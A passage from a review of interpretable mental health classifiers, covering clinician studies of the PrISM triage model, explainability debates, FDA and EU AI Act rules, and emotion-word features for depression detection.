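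The condition about the display is the easiest to satisfy and the weakest. A psychiatrist could switch "insomnia" on and off and watch the score change, even if the network were incomprehensible. That shows how the network behaves only for the combinations the psychiatrist tries. Joyce and colleagues expect many developers to depend on this condition because few complex models can meet the other two.

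An opaque component is hard to avoid with free text, because no short formula turns a sentence into a degree of guilt. Joyce and colleagues recommend confining the opaque part to f and keeping g simple. Their example is a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which one model first scored how abnormal each brain region looked. They would feed those scores into a simple model instead of further network layers. The equivalent for text is a symptom-level model whose final step is a weighted sum.

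They also advise researchers who run many opaque methods on a large dataset to discover which features matter to then build a plain model from those features alone. The researchers must test this model on new patients, because it will look better than it is if they test it on the same data that suggested its features.

The framework also affects how a classifier should present evidence for and against a diagnosis. A fact such as "80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs" describes how common a symptom is among people with a diagnosis, but a psychiatrist needs to know how likely the diagnosis is in a patient with the symptom. Suppose a clinic has 20 patients with psychosis and 200 with depression, and that 80% of those with psychosis and 10% of those with depression have abnormal beliefs. Then 16 patients with psychosis and 20 with depression have abnormal beliefs, so a patient with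 abnormal beliefs has a 44% chance of psychosis. A display that compares the competing diagnoses in this way is more useful than a list of symptoms typical of one of them.

Joyce and colleagues derived all this from published studies and from reasoning about how clinicians think. They did not try it out on clinicians.

### The PrISM model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) let psychologists work with the Probabilistic Integrated Scoring Model (PrISM), which comes close to the framework. PrISM is not a text classifier, because it reads questionnaire answers rather than free text, but its screen contains most of the displays that a text classifier would need.

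The setting was the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in southern Denmark, a free public service that offers online cognitive behavioural therapy to adults across the country. People refer themselves and fill in questionnaires. Psychologists read the answers, decide whom to interview, and choose among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. PrISM predicts which of the four treatments fits.

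Clinicians normally add up the answers to each questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, each of nine answers counts from 0 to 3, which gives a total between 0 and 27. PrISM imitates this sum but learns how much each answer should count:

learned score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + wₙ × answerₙ

No weight can be negative, so a higher answer never lowers the learned score. A penalty during training pushes the weights of unhelpful questions to zero. The model then combines the learned scores with eight background facts, such as whether the person says they have a phobia, into one total for each treatment, and converts the four totals into probabilities:

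probability of a treatment = e^(its total) / (sum of e^(total) over all four treatments)

If the totals were 2 for depression, 1 for social phobia and 0 for each of the other two, the probabilities would be 61% for depression, 22% for social phobia and 8% for each of the others. In Joyce and colleagues' terms, f produces questionnaire scores that any of the clinic's psychologists would recognise, and g is a form of logistic regression.

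To estimate its uncertainty, PrISM makes each prediction 100 times, ignoring a random 5% of its internal connections each time. The screen displays the 100 results for each treatment as a violin plot, which is widest where most of the results lie. The more the results differ, the longer and thinner the violin. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether the violins spread out when a patient differs from those in the training data, which is when a psychologist would most need the warning.

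The researchers used three quarters of the records from 1,068 adults to develop PrISM and the rest to test it. Its balanced accuracy was 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each class, so always choosing the same one of the four treatments would score 0.25. The AUC for each treatment was between 0.91 and 0.98. The label in each record was the treatment that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen, so these figures measure how well PrISM reproduces the clinic's decisions, not whether those decisions were right.

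### Five psychologists at the screen

Kelly and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists on the clinic's screening team, one at a time, for up to an hour. Each worked through four invented patients while thinking aloud. For each patient, they looked at the record, formed a view, ran PrISM and then explored the reasons on the screen.

The violin plots were the most popular display. One psychologist said a screener would probably look only at these unless the case wasn't clear-cut, and then click further. Another would send a patient to the whole team for review if the violins overlapped too much. The psychologists read the shapes correctly, although they kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" even after the researchers had defined both.

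Below the violin plots, one chart ranked the features that supported a prediction and another ranked those that counted against it. For one patient, the PHQ-9 score contributed most to a prediction of depression, followed by not knowing which treatment to apply for. The psychologists found that the ranking resembled their own way of screening. The fourth patient feared bridges and heights but scored low on every questionnaire, and several psychologists could not classify him until the chart drew their attention to a background question on which he had reported a phobia.

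Other parts of the screen worked less well. A bar chart compared total scores from questionnaires with different maximums, which one psychologist warned could make a moderate score look severe. Background facts were a problem when they ranked high for no evident reason. One psychologist complained that the model "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

All five psychologists regarded PrISM's lack of free text as a serious limitation. Applicants to the clinic describe their problems in their own words, and one psychologist said screeners learn the most from these descriptions. Another described applicants whose scores suggest only depression but whose text shows that the clinic has to turn them down. The psychologists also relied on the text for signs of suicide risk. A text classifier could supply this information, but it would have to keep the familiar scores that made PrISM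 easy to follow.

The psychologists would let PrISM send clear cases straight to an interview, provided that it took suicide risk into account, but they would not let it turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. One pointed out that it does not indicate severity. Another said that the model "thinks the same way as a Screener does" but not as a clinician does.

The way the psychologists came to trust PrISM should worry a developer. One was undecided about the first patient and quickly adopted the model's prediction. Another trusted PrISM more as the session went on "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both of them might be wrong. PrISM learned from decisions this same team had made, so their agreement is expected and is poor evidence that either is correct. Kelly and colleagues gave the psychologists no accuracy figures, and some said they would want such evidence before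 using the model in practice.

### What five interviews can establish

Interviews with as few as five users are good at finding common faults in a display. If a fault affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n users encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five users, that probability is 83% for a fault that affects 30% of users but only 23% for one that affects 5%, so the interviews would probably miss a rare but dangerous misreading.

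The same five people tell us little about psychiatrists in general. Even if all five like a display, the share of all such clinicians who would like it could plausibly be as low as half. They make up more than half of this team, so they are a good guide to the clinic itself. But they were psychologists with a favourable attitude to AI, and four of them had already experimented with generative AI in their own time. Anthony Kelly, one of the two people who analysed the interviews, is also lead author of the paper that introduced PrISM.

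The study also can't show whether the displays lead to better decisions, which would require an experiment. The psychologists worked with invented patients and no time pressure, and the researchers did not count errors with and without the explanations.

Kelly and colleagues plan to replace the violin plots with something quicker to read, since the psychologists hoped the tool would save time. They propose conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels. Developers take patients the model has not seen, whose correct labels are known, and check how much probability the model gave to each correct label. They then choose a cut-off low enough that, say, 90% of the correct labels lie above it. For a new patient, the tool lists every label above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 15%, the invented patient with probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% gets the set "depression or social phobia". The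 researchers would display a single label as green, several as amber and an empty set as red. The 90% is an average over patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble those used to set the cut-off. A green result can therefore be wrong, and a clinic would have to check how often this happens.

### Explanations in hospital alerts

Intensive care doctors and nurses gave similar answers, with one important addition. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert listed the three factors that had contributed most to it, according to a post hoc explanation method.

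The researchers deliberately showed interviewees explanations from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. For a second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The interviewees mostly didn't mind the disagreement. They would examine the patient whatever the stated reason, and they cared more about whether the alert was accurate.

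A psychiatrist should hesitate to be as relaxed about wrong explanations. Intensive care staff can look at a monitor and see within seconds that the blood pressure is fine and the breathing is not. A psychiatrist who receives a wrong reason for a depression score has no such monitor and may spend the interview pursuing it. Every alert in the study was also correct, so the interviewees never faced a wrong alert with a convincing explanation. Their tolerance applies only to the harmless case, where the alert is correct.

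Their other views are easier to apply to psychiatry. They thought junior staff and complicated cases needed explanations most, and that the need would shrink as people got used to a tool. Seven of the 14 asked for short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Nine wanted to see the patient's history and other illnesses on the screen, and they had no use for true but unhelpful factors, such as the length of a patient's stay. In psychiatry, one such factor would be "has attended this clinic for two years".

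### Whether a well-tested tool needs an explanation

If clinicians care most about accuracy, a well-tested tool may need no explanation. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on this question and found neither a consensus nor a trend toward one. They identify the ethicist Alex John London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first, and quote at length from his 2019 paper. London argues that medicine understands few of the causes it deals with, and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories that claim to explain their results. His example is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

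Other papers in the review apply the argument to drugs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants and mood stabilisers without fully knowing how they work. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because of its results, so they have little ground to insist on knowing how a classifier works.

Critics reply that results generalize better for drugs than for classifiers. A drug that worked in a trial usually works in other hospitals. One system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but could not grade many photographs in a Thai hospital because they were poorly lit. Mental health classifiers have generalized no better, as the schizophrenia models trained on substitute labels showed.

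Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why, and can refrain if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison for a black box by checking the patient against a description of its training data. This works for age, sex or diagnosis, but it doesn't reveal shortcuts. No description of the people in DAIC-WOZ would have shown that models were relying on the interviewer's questions.

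London's argument also holds only if the tool has been properly tested. A 2025 product review, whose figures appear alongside Correll's *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026), found 84 AI decision support tools for mental health care. Regulators in the US, the EU or the UK had cleared seven of them, and those seven had five published validation studies in total. For nearly all of these products, no one can yet appeal to proven accuracy.

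The opposing camp also has a problem, because many of the available explanations can't do what clinicians want from them. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, draw on a 2021 paper by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who found no reliable way to tell whether a post hoc explanation describes the prediction for this patient or the model's behaviour in general. A radiologist can at least spot an absurd explanation, such as a highlighted shoulder when the software diagnoses a collapsed lung. But if a classifier predicts suicide risk and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, the reason sounds sensible whether or not it affected the score.

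McCradden and colleagues conclude that knowing why a model made a prediction is different from knowing that acting on it will help the patient. Only studies of patients can establish that benefit, just as trials justify a drug. They want clinicians to tell patients how the tool performed in such studies and how its prediction influenced the recommendation.

Their objection applies most strongly to a separate explanation added to a black-box model, and less to a model such as PrISM, which displays the weights and scores it uses to calculate its output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, however, accounts only for the score. It can show that an old suicide attempt raised the score, but the psychiatrist still has to find out whether that attempt is relevant to the patient's state today.

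This suggests that explanations should have a more modest job, showing the psychiatrist what to check. McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who allows an app to scan their posts for suicidal language. After a day of grim news, the patient shares an article and jokes about jumping off the balcony. The app alerts the psychiatrist, who starts the process for a compulsory evaluation even though the patient denies being suicidal. An alert that displayed the post and the article would not prove anything about the patient's state of mind, but it would give the patient and psychiatrist something concrete to discuss, though the psychiatrist would still have to be willing to believe what the patient said.

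Explanations also keep psychiatrists from counting the same evidence twice, which testing cannot do. Blackman and Veerapen point out that in practice a clinician would weigh a black box's output with everything else, though many critics imagine the machine deciding alone. They compare the output to a clinical guideline, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion. But to weigh a score, the clinician has to know how much it adds. Suppose an interview has brought the psychiatrist to a 50% probability of depression. If the classifier's score of 0.80 reflects independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, the probability rises to 80%. If the classifier only picked up the sleeplessness and guilt that the patient has just described, the probability should stay at 50%. However accurate a black box is, it gives the psychiatrist no way to tell these two cases apart.

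Explanation therefore matters more for some uses of a classifier than for others. A black box with strong results on similar patients is a reasonable way to decide whom to interview first, because the interview supplies independent evidence. It is a poor input to the diagnosis that follows. Even Blackman and Veerapen reject black boxes that act without a clinician.

### The US rule on reviewing the basis

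US law gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations. Software that helps diagnose an illness is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

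The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the conditions, but it isn't binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version added conditions that the statute doesn't contain. The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current document, gives its date as 29 January and states that it supersedes the 6 January version. Summaries written in early January therefore describe an outdated text, although the FDA's own web page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives only the month.

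A mental health classifier must meet all four conditions to avoid regulation as a device. The sorting below is an inference from the guidance, and the FDA could decide a particular case differently.

| Condition | Would probably meet it | Would probably fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no medical images and no signals from sensors or laboratory tests | A classifier that reads clinic notes or interview transcripts | A classifier that measures pitch and pauses in a voice recording |
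| Displays or analyses medical information | Symptoms that a patient reports to a clinician | Online behaviour with no accepted link to the illness |
| Supports a health professional's decision without replacing it | A ranked list of possible conditions for a psychiatrist | A lone label while other diagnoses remain open, or a result sent to the patient |
| Lets the professional review the basis | A score with its supporting passages, its training data and its test results | A bare score, or a warning of suicide within 24 hours |

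The suicide warning counts as a device because the FDA thinks that someone making an urgent decision has no time to review the basis for it. The agency also worries about automation bias, or over-reliance on a computer's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. Its guidance treats a prediction of heart trouble in the next 24 hours as a device for similar reasons.

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the condition on review by stating the software's intended users and patients, the inputs it needs and the quality those inputs must have. Developers should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to build it and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant details about each patient and flag missing or unexpected information. The recommendations apply even to proprietary or complex software. The FDA also warns against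 information overload and says that developers may need to test the display on users.

Most of that list is the evidence that people who prioritize accuracy want, plus some information about the individual patient. It contains no test of whether the reasons on the screen produced the score. A fluent rationale unconnected with the score can hardly count as its basis, so a developer who relies on one takes a legal risk as well as a clinical one.

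National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the January revision, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. According to the guidance, this applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, for instance when the alternatives to a diagnosis are highly improbable. This wouldn't cover the classifier's output for the patient with the 0.80, since several other diagnoses remain possible.

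Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device and can require review before sale. A US developer can therefore either make the classifier open to inspection or give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. Only the second option is available for a black box.

### The EU rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that informs diagnosis generally counts as a medical device in the EU. Three of the Act's articles affect what a psychiatrist sees.

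Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and any features that help explain its output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Neither article requires an interpretable model, so a black box could comply if it came with good instructions and the psychiatrist was free to ignore its output.

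Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It is the closest the Act comes to a right to reasons, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. It would cover a patient whom a classifier ranks in an emergency department, but usually not one whose psychiatrist consults a depression classifier at an ordinary appointment. Where the right applies, the explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the score arose.

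None of these duties applies yet to a mental health classifier. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among those products. The delay covers the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14 and the rules on what counts as high-risk. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on those rules, so it appears not to apply in practice before December 2027.

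The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement leaves in place the transparency rules for systems that interact directly with people. A clinic that collects text through an intake chatbot still has to make sure patients know they are talking to a machine.

### A checklist

A clinic can raise these points with a developer before buying, and a developer can use them as a specification. Correll's company says its tool makes no recommendation when information is insufficient and asks about things like past mania or suicidality. The fifth item could work this way.

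1. The output displays the passages that did most to raise and lower the score. When someone removes one of them and reruns the classifier, the score moves in the expected direction.
2. A psychiatrist who is new to the tool can say what each feature means and can confirm it from the text or by asking the patient.
3. The output includes evidence against the label, and it lists the diagnostic criteria on which the text is silent.
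4. The output includes a range or a set of possible labels. Test results show that the classifier makes more errors when the range is wide or the set is large.
5. The documentation names the people, languages and kinds of text for which the tool is unsuitable. The tool gives no score for them, nor for a text that is too short.
6. The developer supplies counts of right and wrong answers for patients like the clinic's own, with the source of the labels.
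7. The clinic has a written rule that the tool may bring a patient forward for an interview but may never turn one away, settle a diagnosis or overrule what the patient says.
8. At least five of the clinic's own clinicians have used the display on realistic cases while someone recorded what they misread.
9. The developer can state whether the tool is a medical device in each country of use, and which version of the rules that answer relies on.

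## Building a classifier on emotion features

An emotion such as "sadness" meets the checklist's requirements for a feature, because any psychiatrist can say what it means and ask a patient about it. Emotions also affect people's wording in ways that software can count. *A Cost-aware Study of Depression Language on Social Media* (Laguna and Araque, 2023) gives the usual reasons for using emotion features to detect depression. Depression is a mood disorder, so it should change the emotions people express, and emotion word lists are interpretable and take little computing power.

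Emotion features cover only some of the nine DSM symptoms of depression. Depressed mood and excessive guilt or worthlessness are emotions, and loss of interest or pleasure is close to one. The others, such as poor sleep and fatigue, are not. Even a perfect measure of emotion would miss the sleeplessness in the message that scored 0.80.

Developers get emotion features from a fixed word list, from a model trained on texts labeled with emotions, or from clusters an algorithm finds within a word list.

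### Counting emotion words

The word list that psychologists know best belongs to Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and reports the percentage of words in each category. Some categories are emotions, such as sadness, anger and anxiety, while others cover pronouns, family, home or leisure. A word can belong to several categories. For example, the 2015 version puts "cried" under sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and the past.

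The NRC (National Research Council of Canada) Emotion Lexicon covers about 14,000 English words. It marks them as positive or negative and links them to any of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. Mohammad (2020), who helped create the lexicon, explains in *Practical and Ethical Considerations* that words can convey an emotion through their core meaning or only through connotation. For example, "funeral" suggests sadness without naming it.

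A developer then has to turn the matches into a fixed set of numbers. Laguna and Araque looked up every word of each English post in a list covering the same eight emotions and kept the highest and mean values for each emotion, giving 16 numbers per post. Logistic regression can add these up as described earlier, and the result looks like a model a psychiatrist could read.

The invented 24-word message shows what can go wrong. Suppose a tiny word list has two categories, sadness ("sad", "cry", "grief", "lonely" and "depression") and guilt ("guilty", "ashamed" and "regret").

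| Word in the message | What the list counts | What the patient wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "guilty" | Guilt | The patient feels guilty |
| "sad" | Sadness | The patient denies being sad |
| "depression" | Sadness | The sister has the diagnosis |
| "empty" | Nothing | The patient feels empty |
| "slept" | Nothing | The patient sleeps badly |

The list correctly gives 4.2% for guilt, but its 8.3% for sadness comes entirely from two errors. It also misses "empty", the only real sign of depressed mood. The display would still look convincing, because a clinician who read the message would suspect depressed mood too. Someone who saw only "sadness: high" would have no reason to check further.

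Longer lists do not remove these errors. Adding "empty" would catch this patient, but it would also flag anyone who mentions an empty fridge. *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (2021) warns that emotion lexicons mostly reflect a word's main sense and can lack common terms from a specialised field. The sister's diagnosis is an example of another problem, which *Tweet Emotion Dynamics* (2022) points out: the emotion in a sentence may belong to the speaker, the listener or someone the speaker mentions. That paper advises extreme caution in drawing conclusions about individuals.

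A developer could add a rule that ignores an emotion word within three words of "not". This would handle "I'm not sad" correctly, but it would also ignore "sad" in "I'm not just sad, I'm desperate". Each added rule makes the feature a little harder to explain.

### How often the counts are right

Two checks against human readers suggest that these errors are common. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (Bantum, 2020) used posts that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Trained coders had marked each emotional word, and two of them agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They had to separate emotional pain from physical pain, so calling chemotherapy physically exhausting did not count as expressing an emotion. All three versions of LIWC found most of the words the coders had marked, and the oldest version matched the coders best. The 2007 and 2015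 versions marked significantly more words that the coders had not, partly because their dictionaries are larger. The 2007 version, for example, added "grace", "joke" and "rancid" to the emotion categories.

In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked some of LIWC's codings by hand in posts by eight people. In the worst categories, precision fell to 49.6% and recall to 41.7%. At that precision, about half of the words counted toward a feature do not belong there. Eight writers are too few to give a general error rate, but enough to show that developers should check the categories before relying on them.

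Errors in single words can average out over a long text, so they need not ruin a prediction. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, used automatic transcripts of 1,108 American primary care visits recorded from 2002 to 2006. In 253 of the visits, the patient had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, which the researchers counted as depression. Logistic regression on the LIWC percentages reached an AUC of 0.74, not far behind a large language model. Sadness words were among the features that most raised the regression's score.

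Sadness words made up only 0.06% of the words in visits with depressed patients and 0.02% in the others. An average transcript had 2,374 tokens (words or parts of words), so the difference is between about one and a half sadness words per visit and half a word. That is enough to separate groups of hundreds of visits, but for one patient, "raised sadness" may mean that somebody said "cry" once. In short texts, a single word can produce a very high percentage. One word in the 24-word message makes up 4.2% of the text, about 70 times the average for depressed patients' visits.

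The words could also come from the provider. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only the patient's side of the conversation, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. With only the provider's side, it was 0.53. Depressed patients used slightly fewer emotion words than other patients, 4.1% against 4.5%. The researchers think the two speakers' signals add up, partly because doctors adapt their language to the patient. Some doctors may also have already known about the depression, in which case the classifier would be relying on their knowledge, as the DAIC-WOZ models relied on the interviewer's. In either case, a psychiatrist would be wrong to treat the sadness feature as a measure of the patient's mood.

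### Emotion models

A model trained on labelled sentences can learn that "not sad" differs from "sad", because it processes the words together. The usual training set is *GoEmotions* (2020), 58,000 Reddit comments that raters labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. A developer can run such a model on each sentence of a patient's text, average the scores for each emotion and combine the averages in a weighted sum. This follows Joyce and colleagues' advice to confine the opaque part to the features and keep the final step simple.

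This approach needs accurate emotion scores, but models predict GoEmotions labels only moderately well. The original baseline had an average F1 of 0.46. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 0.55 with a newer model, and notes that the human raters agreed rather poorly with one another. The comments are short, and more labels seem to fit when the reader can't see the surrounding conversation.

The emotions that matter in a clinic are often the rarest in the training data. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 36,308 training comments that carry exactly one label, of which 12,823 are neutral, 85 express nervousness and 39 express grief. The 27 emotions include sadness and remorse, but not emptiness or hopelessness. A model restricted to them could at best label the patient's emptiness as sadness, which the patient had specifically denied feeling.

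*DepressionEmo* (Rahman, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses labels chosen for depression: anger, cognitive dysfunction, emptiness, hopelessness, loneliness, sadness, suicide intent and worthlessness. These are much closer to what a psychiatrist asks about, although cognitive dysfunction is not really an emotion. The researchers collected 6,037 long Reddit posts, mostly from forums about depression, loneliness and suicide. Because human labelling is expensive, they labelled the posts with four pretrained language models and kept any emotion that at least two models assigned. Three doctoral students checked 100 posts, and agreement was lowest for emptiness.

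The best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.76, but this measures how well it reproduces the four models' labels, some of which are doubtful. One writer described crying for the first time eight months after a break-up, said they no longer wanted their former partner back, and told others in the same position to stay strong. The models labelled this post with sadness, emptiness and hopelessness. A psychiatrist might well accept sadness but would probably question the other two.

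### Bag of Sub-Emotions

Broad categories also group together emotions that suggest different things about a patient. Grief, disappointment and boredom might all count as sadness. In 2019 Mario Ezra Aragón and colleagues proposed the Bag of Sub-Emotions (BoSE), which automatically divides each emotion into finer groups. *Deep Bag-of-Sub-Emotions for Depression Detection in Social Media* (Lara, Aragón and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and extends it.

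1. Take the words that a lexicon lists under each emotion. Lara and colleagues used the NRC lexicon's eight emotions and its positive and negative lists, which makes ten groups.
2. Turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words with similar uses have similar numbers.
3. Within each group, cluster the embeddings. The clustering method decides how many clusters there are and uses one of the words as the centre of each. Every cluster is a sub-emotion, with a label such as "sadness-3".
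4. Replace each word in a person's posts with the label of the nearest sub-emotion.
5. Count the labels, giving less weight to those that appear in nearly everybody's posts.
6. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted counts.

"Nearest" refers to the angle between two embeddings. For a word x and a cluster centre c:

distance = 1 − (x · c) / (|x| × |c|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "slept" is (0.6, 0.8) and the three centres are sadness-3 at (0.8, 0.6), joy-2 at (0, 1) and fear-1 at (1, 0). The cosine distances from "slept" to these centres are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40, so "slept" becomes "sadness-3", the nearest centre.

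A word list leaves most words uncounted, but BoSE gives every word a sub-emotion, even if the word has nothing to do with emotion. "Sister" and "diagnosed" both get one. The label "sadness-3" means only that the centre of the cluster came from the sadness list. To find out what the feature measures, a psychiatrist would have to read the words assigned to it.

### DeepBoSE

In BoSE the clusters are fixed before the classifier sees any depression labels. Lara and colleagues wanted training to adjust them, so they rebuilt the steps as a single neural network, DeepBoSE. In place of one label, each word gets a share of every sub-emotion:

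share of sub-emotion k = e^(−α × distance to k + bₖ) / (sum of the same expression over all sub-emotions)

The number α controls how sharply the shares favour the nearest centre, and bₖ is a learned adjustment. With α = 10 and no adjustment, "slept" would count as 81% sadness-3, 16% joy-2 and 2% fear-1. With α = 100 it would be almost entirely sadness-3. The network adds up the shares over all the words, converts each total x above 1 into log(x) + 1 and sets the other totals to zero. It then multiplies the results by learned weights and passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units to produce a probability.

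Training adjusts the whole network at once, including the positions of the cluster centres. A centre that started at a word for sadness can move toward whatever best separates depressed users from the others, but it keeps its name. Lara and colleagues used a very small learning rate, which limits this movement. The hidden layers reduce interpretability more definitely, because nobody can read the effect of one sub-emotion from a single weight. The network was built for people with hundreds of posts, and it is a poor fit for a 24-word message because few sub-emotions would exceed the threshold total of 1.

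Lara and colleagues tested DeepBoSE on Reddit users from eRisk, an annual competition on early detection of mental health risks. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Test set | Depressed users flagged | Controls wrongly flagged | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "not depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRisk 2017 | 34 of 52 | 20 of 349 | 0.64 | 90.5% | 87.0% |
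| eRisk 2018 | 54 of 79 | 32 of 741 | 0.65 | 93.0% | 90.4% |

These scores equalled or slightly beat those of the competition's winners, who had 0.64 in both years. DeepBoSE improved on the best version of the original BoSE by 0.006 in 2017 and 0.023 in 2018. Correctly flagging one more depressed user in the 2017 test set raises the F1 by about 0.013, so the 2017 gain is smaller than the effect of a single user. DeepBoSE predates large language models and is mainly of interest today as an attempt to keep named features inside a neural network.

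The 2017 data had a serious flaw. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, found that the time of a user's latest post was enough to reach an F1 of 0.78, well above anything DeepBoSE or the winners achieved. The organisers had chosen control users who were active when they collected the data, but had found the depressed users by searching for posts that mention a diagnosis. DeepBoSE takes only words as input, so it cannot use the time directly. But because the two groups were recruited differently, they may also write about different things, and the model can learn those differences.

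### Why did sub-emotions work where word lists failed?

Trotzek and colleagues also averaged scores from LIWC's emotion categories, the NRC lexicon and two sentiment lists over each of the same users' posts, and found no relevant correlation with depression. If anything, the depressed group expressed slightly more emotion of every kind, including positive emotion. The researchers attribute this to the control group, whose posts were often just a news headline or a single word. They dropped the emotion features and kept others, such as counts of "I", "my therapist" and the names of antidepressants.

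The NRC lexicon was useless on this collection as a set of eight averages but competitive as a set of sub-emotions. Lara and colleagues believe the finer categories explain the difference, and they may be right. They report that the learned sub-emotions linked depressed users with anger and sadness. However, BoSE labels every word, so its counts also preserve a rough record of what people write about. If most medical words fall into two or three clusters, those clusters will identify people who discuss their treatment, whatever emotions they are named after.

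One of Lara and colleagues' own examples suggests this. They measured which words most affected DeepBoSE's output for a user who wrote openly about depression, and one of the top words was "DM-IV", evidently the diagnostic manual. This is the same kind of shortcut that the sister's diagnosis would trigger, except that it is now labelled as an emotion. A fair test would be to build the clusters from unemotional words, such as names of tools and foods, and see whether the F1 fell. Lara and colleagues compared DeepBoSE with other versions of BoSE and with the competition's leaders, but not with a version built on such clusters.

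### Swapping the scores

In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (July 2026), Yeh, Chandra and colleagues ran similar controls for LIWC. They tested how adding LIWC scores affects a classifier that already has modern speech and text inputs. Any extra block of numbers can change a classifier's performance, so an improvement would not by itself show that the named categories were responsible. The researchers therefore compared the real scores with three substitutes.

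The rotated version mixes the categories. If the only categories were sadness and self-reference, it might replace them with their sum and difference, which hold the same information but have no psychological names. The shuffled version gives each person another person's complete LIWC profile. The random version draws each score separately from the values seen in training, so the profile doesn't come from any one person.

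The researchers used five collections of recorded speech from people with and without depression, each covering 52 to 275 people. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC are in English and the other three are in Chinese. The researchers started with two existing sets of inputs. One combined general speech and text features, and the other came from WhiSPA, a speech model trained to capture meaning and psychological content. For each combination, they trained two simple classifiers on four fifths of the people and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this 50 times. The table gives the average macro-F1 with the real LIWC scores minus the macro-F1 with the alternative.

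| Real LIWC scores compared with | General speech and text inputs | WhiSPA inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC scores | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated scores | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Shuffled scores | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random scores | +0.006 | −0.003 |

None of the eight planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the researchers acknowledge that none could have been. They tested whether the differences in the five collections point the same way more often than chance would produce. Five differences can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, and the two most extreme patterns together have a probability of 2/32, or 0.0625. The smallest possible p-value was therefore above the usual threshold of 0.05.

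With the general inputs, real LIWC scores beat shuffled and random ones in every collection, but by less than 0.01 on average. In the same test on sentence embeddings, real embeddings beat shuffled ones by 0.082, about ten times as much. LIWC may therefore add a little information about the individual, but a classifier given someone else's profiles does nearly as well.

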